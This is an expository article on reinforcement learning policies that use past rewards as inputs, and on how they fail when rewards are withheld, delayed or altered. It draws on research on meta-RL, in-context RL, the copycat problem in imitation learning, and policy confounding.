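# Policies That Rely on Observed Reward, and How They Fail When It Is Withheld or Altered

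## Past reward as an input to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, its environment produces a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Many agents no longer use reward once training ends. Others still receive their past rewards as input while they act, alongside data from cameras or other sensors, so changing those rewards can change their behaviour in deployment. Such an agent can use its rewards to work out which of several tasks it faces, but it is also vulnerable to rewards that are missing, late or false.

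At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may be the complete state of the environment or only a part of it, such as a camera image. It takes an action $a_t$, and the environment generates a reward $r_t$. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has received into a probability for each possible action. In practice it is a neural network, and the network's weights, written $\theta$, determine the rule. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the episode's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

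$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the expected return high. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives these standard definitions in full.

### Two roles of reward

In that account, only the training algorithm uses reward, to compute how to change $\theta$. A policy can also receive reward as an input, and either use is possible without the other. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), the network received its previous action and the resulting reward at every step, and the training algorithm used the same reward to adjust the weights.

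The difference shows when one writes the policies down. A policy that acts on the current observation alone has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

while a policy that acts on its whole history, rewards included, has the form

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\; a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\; r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

Most developers freeze $\theta$ at deployment. If two runs after that have identical observations and actions up to step $t$ but different rewards, the first expression gives the same action probabilities in both, because it does not include $r$. The second can give different ones. During training, a change in reward alters both policies because it alters $\theta$. Once $\theta$ is frozen, a change in reward can directly affect only the second. A policy that remembers observations and actions but receives no rewards also gives the same action probabilities in both runs.

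If a video game draws the score on the screen, the reward is already in $o_t$, so a policy that sees the screen has reward as an input whether or not its designer intended it. The second expression allows a policy to respond to reward, but training may still produce weights that ignore it.

### Why designers supply it

When the observation $o_t$ gives the complete state and the task never changes, some optimal policy uses $o_t$ alone, so past rewards add nothing. They can help when the agent has to find out what the task is.

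*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) includes a toy problem called Semi-Circle among its benchmarks. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the observation leaves out part of the state.) The agent sees its own position on a plane that also contains a goal, and the reward is 1 within a set distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere. The goal affects only the reward, so an agent without a reward input would have no sign of the goal even while standing on it.

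Problems like this belong to meta-reinforcement learning: training over many tasks so that the policy adapts to a new one from its own experience. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task $w$ as a part of the state that the agent never sees and that stays the same throughout. Assume, as they do, that the observation otherwise shows the full state. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each task after $t-1$ steps:

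$$p(w \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(w)\, p_0(o_1 \mid w) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} P(o_{i+1} \mid o_i, a_i, w)\; R(r_i \mid o_i, a_i, o_{i+1}, w).$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of task $w$ in the training distribution, $p_0$ the probability of the starting state, $P$ the probability of each move from state to state, and $R$ the probability of each reward. The agent's own action probabilities do not appear because it chose its actions without access to $w$, so those probabilities are the same under every task and cancel out. If the tasks also share their starting states and dynamics, those factors cancel too, and only the rewards provide evidence about the task. In Wind, another of Ni and colleagues' toy problems, the evidence comes from the moves between states instead. An unknown constant push displaces the agent at every step, and the reward does not depend on the push. The agent can infer the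 push from the difference between where it steered and where it ended up.

Humplik and colleagues show that an optimal policy needs only the current state and this distribution over tasks (its belief, in the statistical sense), with no other information from the past. Calculating the belief exactly is feasible only in the simplest problems, so in the rest a trained network has to approximate it.

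One of the simple problems is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In a version that Wang and colleagues used, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and a failure pays 0. Which arm is the better one changes from episode to episode, with even odds. Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 and receives 1. Then

$$p(\text{arm 1 is better} \mid r = 1) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.5}{0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

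If the reward had been 0, the belief that arm 1 is the better arm would have been 0.25. After the single payout, arm 1 has a 62.5 per cent chance of paying next time ($0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$) and arm 2 has a 37.5 per cent chance, so the agent should pull arm 1 again. A second payout raises the belief to 0.9, while a failure returns it to 0.5. In an easier version, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one payout is enough to reach 0.9. How much a reward of 1 should move the agent therefore depends on the tasks in the training distribution, and a policy with frozen weights gives reward the same weight in deployment as it learned to in training.

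Without reward, the belief stays at 0.5 because the agent's own pulls reveal nothing about the arms. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the reward input while keeping the previous action and the step number, and performance fell to chance on every bandit task. Retraining could not have helped, since the remaining inputs held no information about which arm was better. The result therefore shows that reward was necessary in these tasks, but not that it is necessary in tasks where the observations are also informative.

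### Recurrent networks, transformers and language models

The first such policies were recurrent networks, which carry internal activations from one step to the next. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave its network the state, the last action, the last reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. The activations persisted across several episodes of the same task and reset only when a new task began. Training maximised total reward over all of these episodes, which made it worthwhile to spend early steps finding out what the task was. The result is a slow outer loop of learning that changes the weights over many tasks, and a fast inner loop that changes only the activations within a single task.

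Both groups tested the inner loop on bandits. Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each, then tested it on 300 new episodes with the learning rate set to zero. With two independent arms, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, the Bayes-optimal method here. These results average the best 5 of 100 hyperparameter settings, so a typical run would look worse. Duan and colleagues' network collected an average of 83.5 from 100 pulls of a ten-armed bandit, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9 against the index's 463.7. The same architecture matched the index when they trained it to copy the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer-loop training rather than an inability of the network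 to use its rewards. Beck and colleagues note that a policy trained this way may generalise poorly to tasks outside the training distribution.

Later work replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which processes a stored sequence directly. The approach came to be called in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model with fixed weights adapts to the past actions and rewards in its input. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and the context $C_t$ is a list of state, action and reward triples, one for every step already taken. Each step adds a triple to $C_t$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) add that a prompt alone is not enough, and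 that the context must contain evidence the model can use to change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task. They also warn that a longer context provides more evidence only while the task stays the same, because old rewards can mislead the model after a change.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation. The method first runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and saves its entire learning history. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in stretches of these histories that span several episodes. Because the actions in the histories get better over time, the transformer has to reproduce this improvement to predict them well. At deployment, it starts with an empty context and fills it with its own experience. The original algorithm was trained on reward, but the transformer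 is trained only to predict actions and receives reward only as an input.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, described in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), receives a current state and a set of past interactions from a task, and is trained to predict the optimal action for that state. It does not need learning histories. This training comes close to teaching the model the Bayesian calculation directly. The paper links the model to posterior sampling, in which an agent draws a task at random from its current belief and acts as if that task were the real one.

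A language model can use past rewards without having been trained to do so. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) ask a model for a response, score it numerically, and prompt the model again with all its earlier responses and their scores. They report that responses improve as the context grows, even when the same model supplies the scores, though other researchers dispute how much of the gain comes from the scores. Unlike a worked example, which pairs a question with its correct answer, a score only grades an answer the model has already given, so the model must still find a better one. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) argues that a transformer's attention mechanism can help find one by weighting earlier answers by their rewards, much as REINFORCE, a classic training algorithm, weights actions when it updates a network. The argument does not establish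 that any given model actually works this way.

### What happens when the inputs vary

Most of these designs include a reward input on the assumption that it is useful. Ni and colleagues trained recurrent policies on 21 environments with different combinations of past observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode flags. They also varied the training algorithm, network type and memory length. For each group of environments, they then picked the single configuration with the best average performance.

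| Group of environments | What the observation leaves out | Widest input tried | Input in the best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Mostly a goal, target speed or direction | Observations, actions, rewards, end flags | All four |
| Partly hidden robot state | Velocities, or positions and angles | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations, actions |
| Robustness | The robot's density and friction | Observations, actions | Observations |
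| Generalisation | The robot's density, friction and power | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations |
| Temporal credit assignment | Earlier events on which a late reward depends | Observations | Observations |

Reward was an optional input in three of the five groups, but the best configuration used it only in meta-reinforcement learning, where most of the missing information is in the reward function. This result fits the Bayesian account, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of inputs, because the best configurations also differ in other ways and each is based on four random seeds.

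One comparison changed only the inputs. In Walker-P, a simulated walking robot's policy receives positions and angles but no velocities. Adding past rewards to observations and actions raised the average return by 37 per cent, from 981.6 to 1345.0. Ni and colleagues chose this environment for their table because the change made the largest difference there, so the figure is nearer the maximum than the typical effect. They also saw improvements on other tasks with hidden velocities. They suggest that the reward helps reveal how fast the robot's body is moving.

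The task in Walker-P is always to walk, and the reward substitutes for a sensor. Ni and colleagues also note that, in theory, a policy can infer hidden velocities from a few consecutive positions. To the extent that this holds for Walker-P, the reward was a convenient source of information that the policy could have got from its observations. Relying on the reward would then be a shortcut if those observations still worked in deployment after the reward was gone.

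### Withheld, delayed and tampered reward

The true reward is the reward the environment generates, whether or not the policy receives it. The reward input is the past reward that the policy receives as part of its observation. The two are the same in the training set-ups above but can differ in deployment. A withheld reward is a true reward that counts towards the return but does not reach the policy. A delayed reward reaches the policy later than it did in training, after the policy has acted again. A tampered reward is a reward input that someone or something has made different from the true reward, as when an attacker poisons the rewards in a Decision-Pretrained Transformer's context.

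## The copycat problem in imitation learning

In Walker-P, the reward was a convenient substitute for velocities that the policy could in theory have inferred from its observations. Imitation learning has a better documented fault of this kind, in which the convenient input is the previous action. An imitation learner trains on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver, instead of on reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. Given $N$ recorded pairs of an input $x_i$ and the expert's action $a_i^e$, training looks for the weights that make the expert's actions most probable:

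$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i^e \mid x_i).$$

Reward does not appear in this formula, although the finished policy is still meant to collect a high return. The input can be the current observation or a history of observations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that several groups got their best results from the current observation alone, even though a history should help, since a single camera image does not show how fast the other cars are moving. Adding history made the policies better at predicting the expert's actions in recordings kept out of training, but worse at the task.

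De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the copycat problem as a mistake about causes. They imagine two policies trained to imitate the same recorded drives. The first sees the road and the dashboard, while the second has the dashboard masked out. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first policy can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it waits for the light and never brakes. The second policy drives better despite having less information, because it has to respond to what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

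Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Wen and colleagues coined the term "copycat problem" for a common case in which the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023) note in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* that this case is also called the inertia problem or the latching effect.

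### How copying arises

Suppose that in an expert's recordings the car is stationary on 95 per cent of the frames that follow a stationary frame. A policy that repeats the previous action will be right on 95 per cent of those frames and wrong only when the driver pulls away. It will do equally well on new recordings of the same driver. A policy that ignores the previous action and looks at the traffic light, but misreads it on one frame in ten, will be right 90 per cent of the time. The copying policy therefore scores higher on both the training data and the held-out data.

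In deployment, the previous action is the policy's own. After the copier stops at a red light, it stays still when the light turns green because its last action was to stay still. The same thing happens on every later frame, so it never leaves. If it sampled its actions with the probabilities in the recordings, it would pull away after 20 frames on average, whatever the colour of the light. The policy that looks at the light would move forward on one red frame in ten. But if its misreadings are independent, the chance that it has still not moved three frames after the light turns green is one in a thousand. Accuracy on recordings does not distinguish errors that persist from errors that are corrected on the next frame.

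Even on the recordings, copying does slightly worse than a policy that reads the light perfectly, which would be right every time. But copying is easier to find, and once a network copies, only 5 per cent of these frames still produce an error from which it could learn about the light.

Wen and colleagues propose two conditions for the problem: the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time, and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. A driving policy may be able to recover past actions even if it isn't given them, since two consecutive frames show whether the car moved. Strong correlation between actions is typical of driving data. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, measured the change in steering and acceleration between successive steps in 100 hours of simulated driving.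 The squared change was below 0.001 on 68.8 per cent of steps and reached 0.1 on only 9 per cent.

### Experiments on copying

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the previous action to the observation in two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In the control tasks, the policy received the previous action as an extra number, while a comparison policy received random noise in its place. In the games, a symbol for the previous action appeared in a corner of the screen, while the comparison policy saw the ordinary screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward, while the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, adding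 the previous action lowered both the held-out error and the reward.

In their measurements on MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action. The two variables that determined the next action carried 0.71 and 0.38 bits, so the previous action, though misleading, was more informative than one of the real causes.

Images can contain such cues without anyone adding them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a video game that displays the score. A policy cloned from the full screen averaged 3.1, but its average fell to −15.6 when a mask covered the score at test time. A policy trained with the score masked averaged 15.9 on the full screen.

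De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from another group, which cloned driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy with the history predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove about half as far and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

The history could have harmed these driving policies in several ways, so Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying. In six simulated robot tasks, they hid everything except joint positions and trained clones of the expert to act on the last two observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its nine previous actions. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six tasks, with a prediction error about eight times smaller on Hopper and nearly 40 times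 smaller on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

Predictability alone doesn't show that a clone is copying, because a clone that learns the average of an expert's noisy actions will be more predictable than the expert without copying anything. The rewards also complicate the claim that history hurts performance, since adding the second observation in this experiment raised the average reward on five of the six tasks. On Walker2d, for example, it rose from 363 to 592, while the expert collected 2,428. Copying can therefore hold a policy back even when history helps overall. The better evidence for copying is that performance rose when Wen and colleagues suppressed it.

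### Remedies

Their method splits the policy into an encoder, which turns the observations into a set of features $e_t$, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features. The encoder trains to help the decoder and defeat the adversary. Removing everything about $a_{t-1}$ would go too far, because the previous action and the correct next action have much in common. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action $a_t$, so that the encoder gains nothing by hiding information the two actions share. In terms of entropy, or remaining uncertainty, the encoder maximises

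$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$$

while keeping what the decoder needs. The full method also adds noise to the features and penalises the amount of information they carry.

This full method raised the average reward on all six tasks. The reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d, but only from 565 to 671 on Humanoid, where the expert collected 4,963. The clones' actions also became less predictable on every task. On Hopper, the adversary without the extra noise and penalty increased the prediction error on expert data about tenfold, yet more than doubled the reward. Wen and colleagues report no significant gain for policies that work from images.

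Chuang and colleagues wanted a method that would work on images. They train one network on the history to predict the change in action, $d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, and pass its internal features $m_t$ to a second network, which also sees the current image and chooses the action. The second network's errors do not alter the first, so they cannot push the previous action back into the features. The justification is a bound on the information that the features add about the next action once the previous one is known:

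$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(d_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(d_t \mid m_t).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so training the network to predict $d_t$ raises the bound. The bound does not guarantee that $m_t$ contains no information about the previous action. The current image is also essential. A controller that only added the predicted change to the previous action failed every driving episode.

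They compared this method with several others in CARLA, a driving simulator, and on simulated robots that the policy observed only through images. The driving column below shows the number of successful episodes in dense traffic, with the same town and weather as in training.

| Method | Driving successes | HalfCheetah reward | Walker2D reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 4 | 481 |
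| Image history | 34.1 | 615 | 614 |
| History dropped at random | 35.6 | 96 | 594 |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 31.2 | 270 | 534 |
| More weight on frames where the action changes | 41.9 | 819 | 769 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 | 914 | 800 |
| Expert labels on the learner's own states (DAgger) | 42.7 | 822 | 699 |

Driving required history, but the plain history policy still failed as the mechanism predicts. Many of its cars stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. To check the cause, Chuang and colleagues took recorded frames in which the car was moving and the policy's predicted action was to keep driving, then replaced the whole history with copies of the current frame. This left the road ahead unchanged but made the car appear to have been standing still. The plain history policy switched to stopping in 40.88 per cent of cases, compared with 16.18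 per cent for the policy with the new features, so their method reduced the reliance on past motion but did not eliminate it.

Random dropping is the simplest remedy, but its results are the least consistent. It blanks out part of the history during training so that the policy cannot always depend on it. De Haan and colleagues found that it helped on MountainCar and Hopper but on only one of the three Atari games. Wen and colleagues found it worse than leaving the history intact on five of their six tasks. They suggest that the method is suitable when one known input carries the misleading cue. When the cue is spread across whole observations, dropping them also removes the velocity information that made the history useful.

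Seo and colleagues replace the adversary with a term in the training objective that directly penalizes the policy's features for leaking past actions. They measure this leakage with a kernel-based statistic for conditional independence, and report that their method significantly outperformed earlier ones on benchmark datasets.

These methods all work from fixed recordings, but others gather evidence that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs masked, then ran it with different masks and kept the one that earned the most reward. After a few dozen episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, it performed nearly as well as the policies without the misleading cue. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose what to mask by varying the system's starting state, and need neither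 an expert to consult nor a reward. DAgger, the last method in the table, runs the learner and asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. The training data then includes cases in which the previous action was the learner's own mistake and the correct next action differed from it. With 1,000 queries, Wen and colleagues' Walker2d policy earned a reward of 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428.

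### Later results on driving, robots and drones

Driving recordings are a poor test of copying because the cars in them usually keep doing what they were already doing. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) therefore kept the first second of real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and added new destinations, such as a left turn where the original car went straight. This expanded 3,888 scenes to about 9,096. MTR, an imitation-based planner, reached the goal in 51.0 per cent of the original scenes and 20.6 per cent of the expanded set. This drop is weak evidence of copying, because MTR does not receive the goal as an input and so cannot aim its most probable path at a new one. When the simulator instead chose whichever of MTR's six predicted paths ended nearest the goal, the planner succeeded in 30.8 per cent of the expanded set.

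Adding reinforcement learning raised that figure to 49.6 per cent. The share of cars that got stuck fell from 44.7 to 1.3 per cent, but collisions rose from 15.6 to 22.3 per cent and driving off the road rose from 8.9 to 26.8 per cent. The reinforcement learner also received the goal, so the improvement may be due to better information as well as less copying.

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *BPP* that histories hurt physical robots' performance even in tasks that need memory. Across four tasks, such as searching drawers for a key, policies given only the current observation succeeded in 14.4 per cent of trials, and policies given a plain history succeeded in 12.8 per cent. Some of the history policies made the motions of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper. Mark and colleagues argue that copying the last action is only one of several misleading patterns in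 a history, and they attribute the underlying problem to demonstrations covering only a tiny fraction of the histories a robot can produce. Their method keeps only a few key moments, chosen by a vision-language model, and succeeded in 53.6 per cent of trials. Consistent with their argument, a plain history policy caught up on one task once it had enough demonstrations.

They also found that policies trained to predict 50 future actions at a time relied less on misleading patterns than policies trained to predict 10. A likely reason is that the previous action predicts the next one much better than it predicts the fiftieth. In a simulated password-entry task, they tried to force the network to learn better features by training it to output how many buttons the robot had pressed. This made its counts on expert recordings more accurate but cut the success rate from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent.

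The clearest recent example of copying is the simulated drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), which was cloned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the camera image or goal changed the policy's command by 0.01 metres per second, while replacing the previous command changed it by 0.85. Withholding the previous command did not fix the problem, because the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

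After one round of DAgger, the policy succeeded in 21.1 per cent of 180 missions. Lee then tried removing inputs, dropping them at random, and giving more weight to frames where the action changes, but none did better than that first round. Each method had only one training run, so the differences between the remedies are uncertain, but the swaps leave little doubt about what the original policy was using.

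### Conditions for a reward version

Reliance on reward is the same kind of fault as the copycat problem only if three conditions hold. First, past reward must predict the right action well during training, as the previous action does in an expert's recordings. Second, past reward must be easier to use than the observation that determines the right action, as repeating the last action is easier than recognising a green light. Third, something in deployment must break the link between the reward input and the right action, as happens to a cloned policy when the previous action it receives is its own instead of the expert's.

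## When reliance on reward is a shortcut

A policy may rely on its reward input because no other input indicates which action to take. It may also rely on reward when its observations contain the same information, because reward was easier to use during training. That unnecessary reliance is a shortcut, and it can fail where a policy that used its observations would still work. Two invented examples, a bandit and a lamp, illustrate the difference and are simple enough to work out by hand.

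### A bandit and a lamp

The bandit has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, a failure pays 0, and either arm is equally likely to be the good one. The policy follows a fixed rule: repeat the last arm if the shown reward was 1, and switch if it was 0. If $q$ is the chance that it pulls the good arm, its mean true reward is

$$m = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

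When the shown rewards are true, the policy stays on the good arm with probability 0.8 and leaves the bad arm with probability 0.8. Its next pull is therefore good with probability 0.8 whichever arm it just pulled, and its mean reward is 0.68. If every shown reward is 0, it switches arms every round, so it pulls the good arm half the time and averages 0.50. If the shown rewards are inverted, it leaves the good arm and stays on the bad arm, each with probability 0.8, so it pulls the good arm with probability 0.2 and averages 0.32.

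Late rewards take one more step. Suppose each reward arrives one round late, so that the policy applies the result of the pull before last to the arm it pulled last. If those two pulls were of the same arm, the delay does no harm and the next pull is good with probability 0.8. If they were of different arms, the policy treats evidence about one arm as evidence about the other, and the probability is 0.2. The policy pulls the same arm twice running whenever the reward it sees in between is 1, which in the long run happens with probability $m$. So

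$$q = 0.8m + 0.2(1-m) = 0.2 + 0.6m,$$

and combining the two equations gives $q = 0.5$ and a mean reward of 0.50. The late rewards still contain useful evidence. A policy that credited each payout to the arm that earned it would get back to 0.68, but the frozen policy has a rule that only suits punctual rewards.

As in the earlier bandits, a policy can identify the good arm only from reward. Without a reward input it cannot average more than 0.50, so it has to rely on reward to do better. A policy that uses the only evidence available will do badly when that evidence is false, but removing the reward input would remove the benefit along with the risk.

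In the other example, a lamp is green or red equally often and stays lit throughout the episode. The agent must take a first step, which gives a reward of +1 if the lamp is green and −1 if it is red. It then chooses a direction, and the correct direction is left if the lamp is green and right if it is red. One policy chooses based on the lamp's color, while another goes left after a reward of +1 and right after −1.

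| Reward shown after the first step | Lamp-led policy: right choices | Reward-led policy: right choices |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 100% | 100% |
| Always 0 (withheld) | 100% | 50% |
| Inverted | 100% | 0% |

The reward-led policy never received a 0 in training, so its response to one is arbitrary. That response cannot depend on the lamp, so it is right half the time. When the rewards are inverted, the policy goes the wrong way in every episode, even though the lamp is visible.

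The two policies collect the same return in training, so the return cannot show which one an agent learned. The training procedure does not determine this either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, matching the colour rather than the shape, 89 per cent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and training mazes.

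They traced much of this to how images are stored. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. On a plain black background, agents that had to choose between a red line and a green line split about evenly, and many showed no strong preference. Both cues are visual, but they are redundant in the same way as the lamp and its reward. A developer who retrains the lamp agent with a new seed could likewise get a different policy with the same score.

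### Testing for a shortcut

A formal definition from robotics fits the lamp example well. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concerns robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. It writes $T$ for the task in the instruction, $U$ for the visual information needed to carry it out, $Z$ for an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ for the action. In training, the cue carries information about the task, so $I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$, and two policies can fit:

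$$\pi_{\text{intended}}(A \mid U, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_{\text{shortcut}}(A \mid U, Z).$$

The lamp corresponds to $T$ and the reward to $Z$. The two policies act alike as long as the lamp and reward agree. *When Listening Becomes Easier* therefore pairs an instruction with a cue that belonged to a different instruction in training, and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task. Inverting the lamp agent's reward is the same kind of test, and the reward-led policy would follow its cue, the reward, in every episode.

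Crossing the cues shows whether a policy relies on reward, but not whether it had an alternative, since the bandit policy also follows an inverted reward. To separate the cases, one also has to train a policy without a reward input on the same task. That policy would score 0.50 in the bandit and 100 per cent with the lamp. Reliance on reward is a shortcut when changing the reward input changes the frozen policy's behaviour, a policy without that input could do just as well, and the observations that such a policy needs still work in deployment.

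A good score without reward proves that the observations were enough, but a bad score could mean either that they were not or only that the policy did not learn to use the information in them. In *Vintix* (2025), a transformer learned to control simulated robots from recorded learning histories, and a variant trained without rewards performed significantly worse. This is good evidence that reward helped the model improve in context, but it does not show how much of the help came from information that the observations lacked. The gain from adding reward in Walker-P is ambiguous in the same way.

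The choice of replacement reward matters as well. A zero may be meaningless to one policy and mean failure to another, as it does in the bandit. A policy can also use both cues at once, and then withholding and inverting the reward can give very different impressions. Suppose the lamp agent goes left with probability

$$\sigma(u x + v r),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x$ is +1 for green and −1 for red, and $r$ is the shown reward. In training $r = kx$, where $k$ is the size of the reward ($k=1$ in the example above). If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient training changes $v$ by $k$ times as much as $u$ at every update, because its input is $k$ times as large. The lamp then contributes $ux$ to the decision and the reward contributes $k^2ux$.

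When this policy has been trained until it is right 99.3 per cent of the time, the total inside the brackets is 5 on a green lamp. With $k=1$, each cue contributes half of that total. Withholding the reward lowers the score only to 92 per cent, while inverting it makes the cues cancel and lowers the score to 50 per cent. With rewards of ±10, the lamp contributes a hundredth as much as the reward, and the score is 51 per cent with the reward withheld and below 1 per cent with it inverted. If the policy instead always takes its more probable action, withholding the reward does not lower the score, even with the large rewards, because the lamp's tiny contribution still favours the correct action. Inverting the large rewards still gives a score of zero. A developer who tested this policy only by withholding the reward would wrongly conclude that the policy hardly used it.

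### Policy confounding

The lamp agent's first reward reveals the colour whatever the agent does, but other cues are informative only because the agent follows a particular policy, which creates a correlation between observations that would not otherwise exist. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

Suau and colleagues' main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start of the maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The correct goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step subtracts 0.1. After the start, the agent sees only its location, though it can remember past observations. Once it has learned to take the upper path on green and the lower path on purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals the colour. Relying on location is optimal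 until something moves the agent off its path. Suau and colleagues test this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its location then heads for the wrong goal.

The formal account concerns which variables an agent can afford to ignore. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a representation that keeps only some of the variables in the full state $s$ (with the history included in the state where memory matters). It is Markov if it predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full state does, in every state. A π-Markov representation has to manage this only in $S^\pi$, the states that policy $\pi$ visits, and for the actions that $\pi$ takes there:

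$$R(s_t,a_t) = R^\pi(\Phi^\pi(s_t),a_t),$$

$$\sum_{s' \in \{s_{t+1}\}^{\Phi}_{\pi}} T(s' \mid s_t,a_t) = \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi^\pi(s_t),a_t).$$

$R$ is the reward function, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and the sum runs over the visited states that have the same representation as $s_{t+1}$. In the T-Maze, a Markov representation must include both the signal and the location. Under the optimal policy, location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

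Policy confounding is the gap between what a representation predicts on the usual path and what it would predict off it. A representation is confounded by $\pi$ if, for some states and some action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t),a_t) \ne R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t)$$

or

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t),a_t) \ne \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)),a_t).$$

The do-operator, a term from the study of causation, stands for an intervention. Here it means setting the kept variables to given values and including every state with those values, even states the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path gets +1, but one placed directly at the green goal may get +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

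In the experiments, the result depended on how varied the training data was. PPO, an on-policy method, trains only on data from the current policy. Its return in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on its two paths, while its return in the ordinary maze stayed high. DQN, an off-policy method, also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, and it performed optimally in both mazes long after it had converged. DQN kept its performance in the icy maze when it stored 100,000 experiences, but lost some of it when it stored only the latest 10,000, because it no longer had the older, more varied experience.

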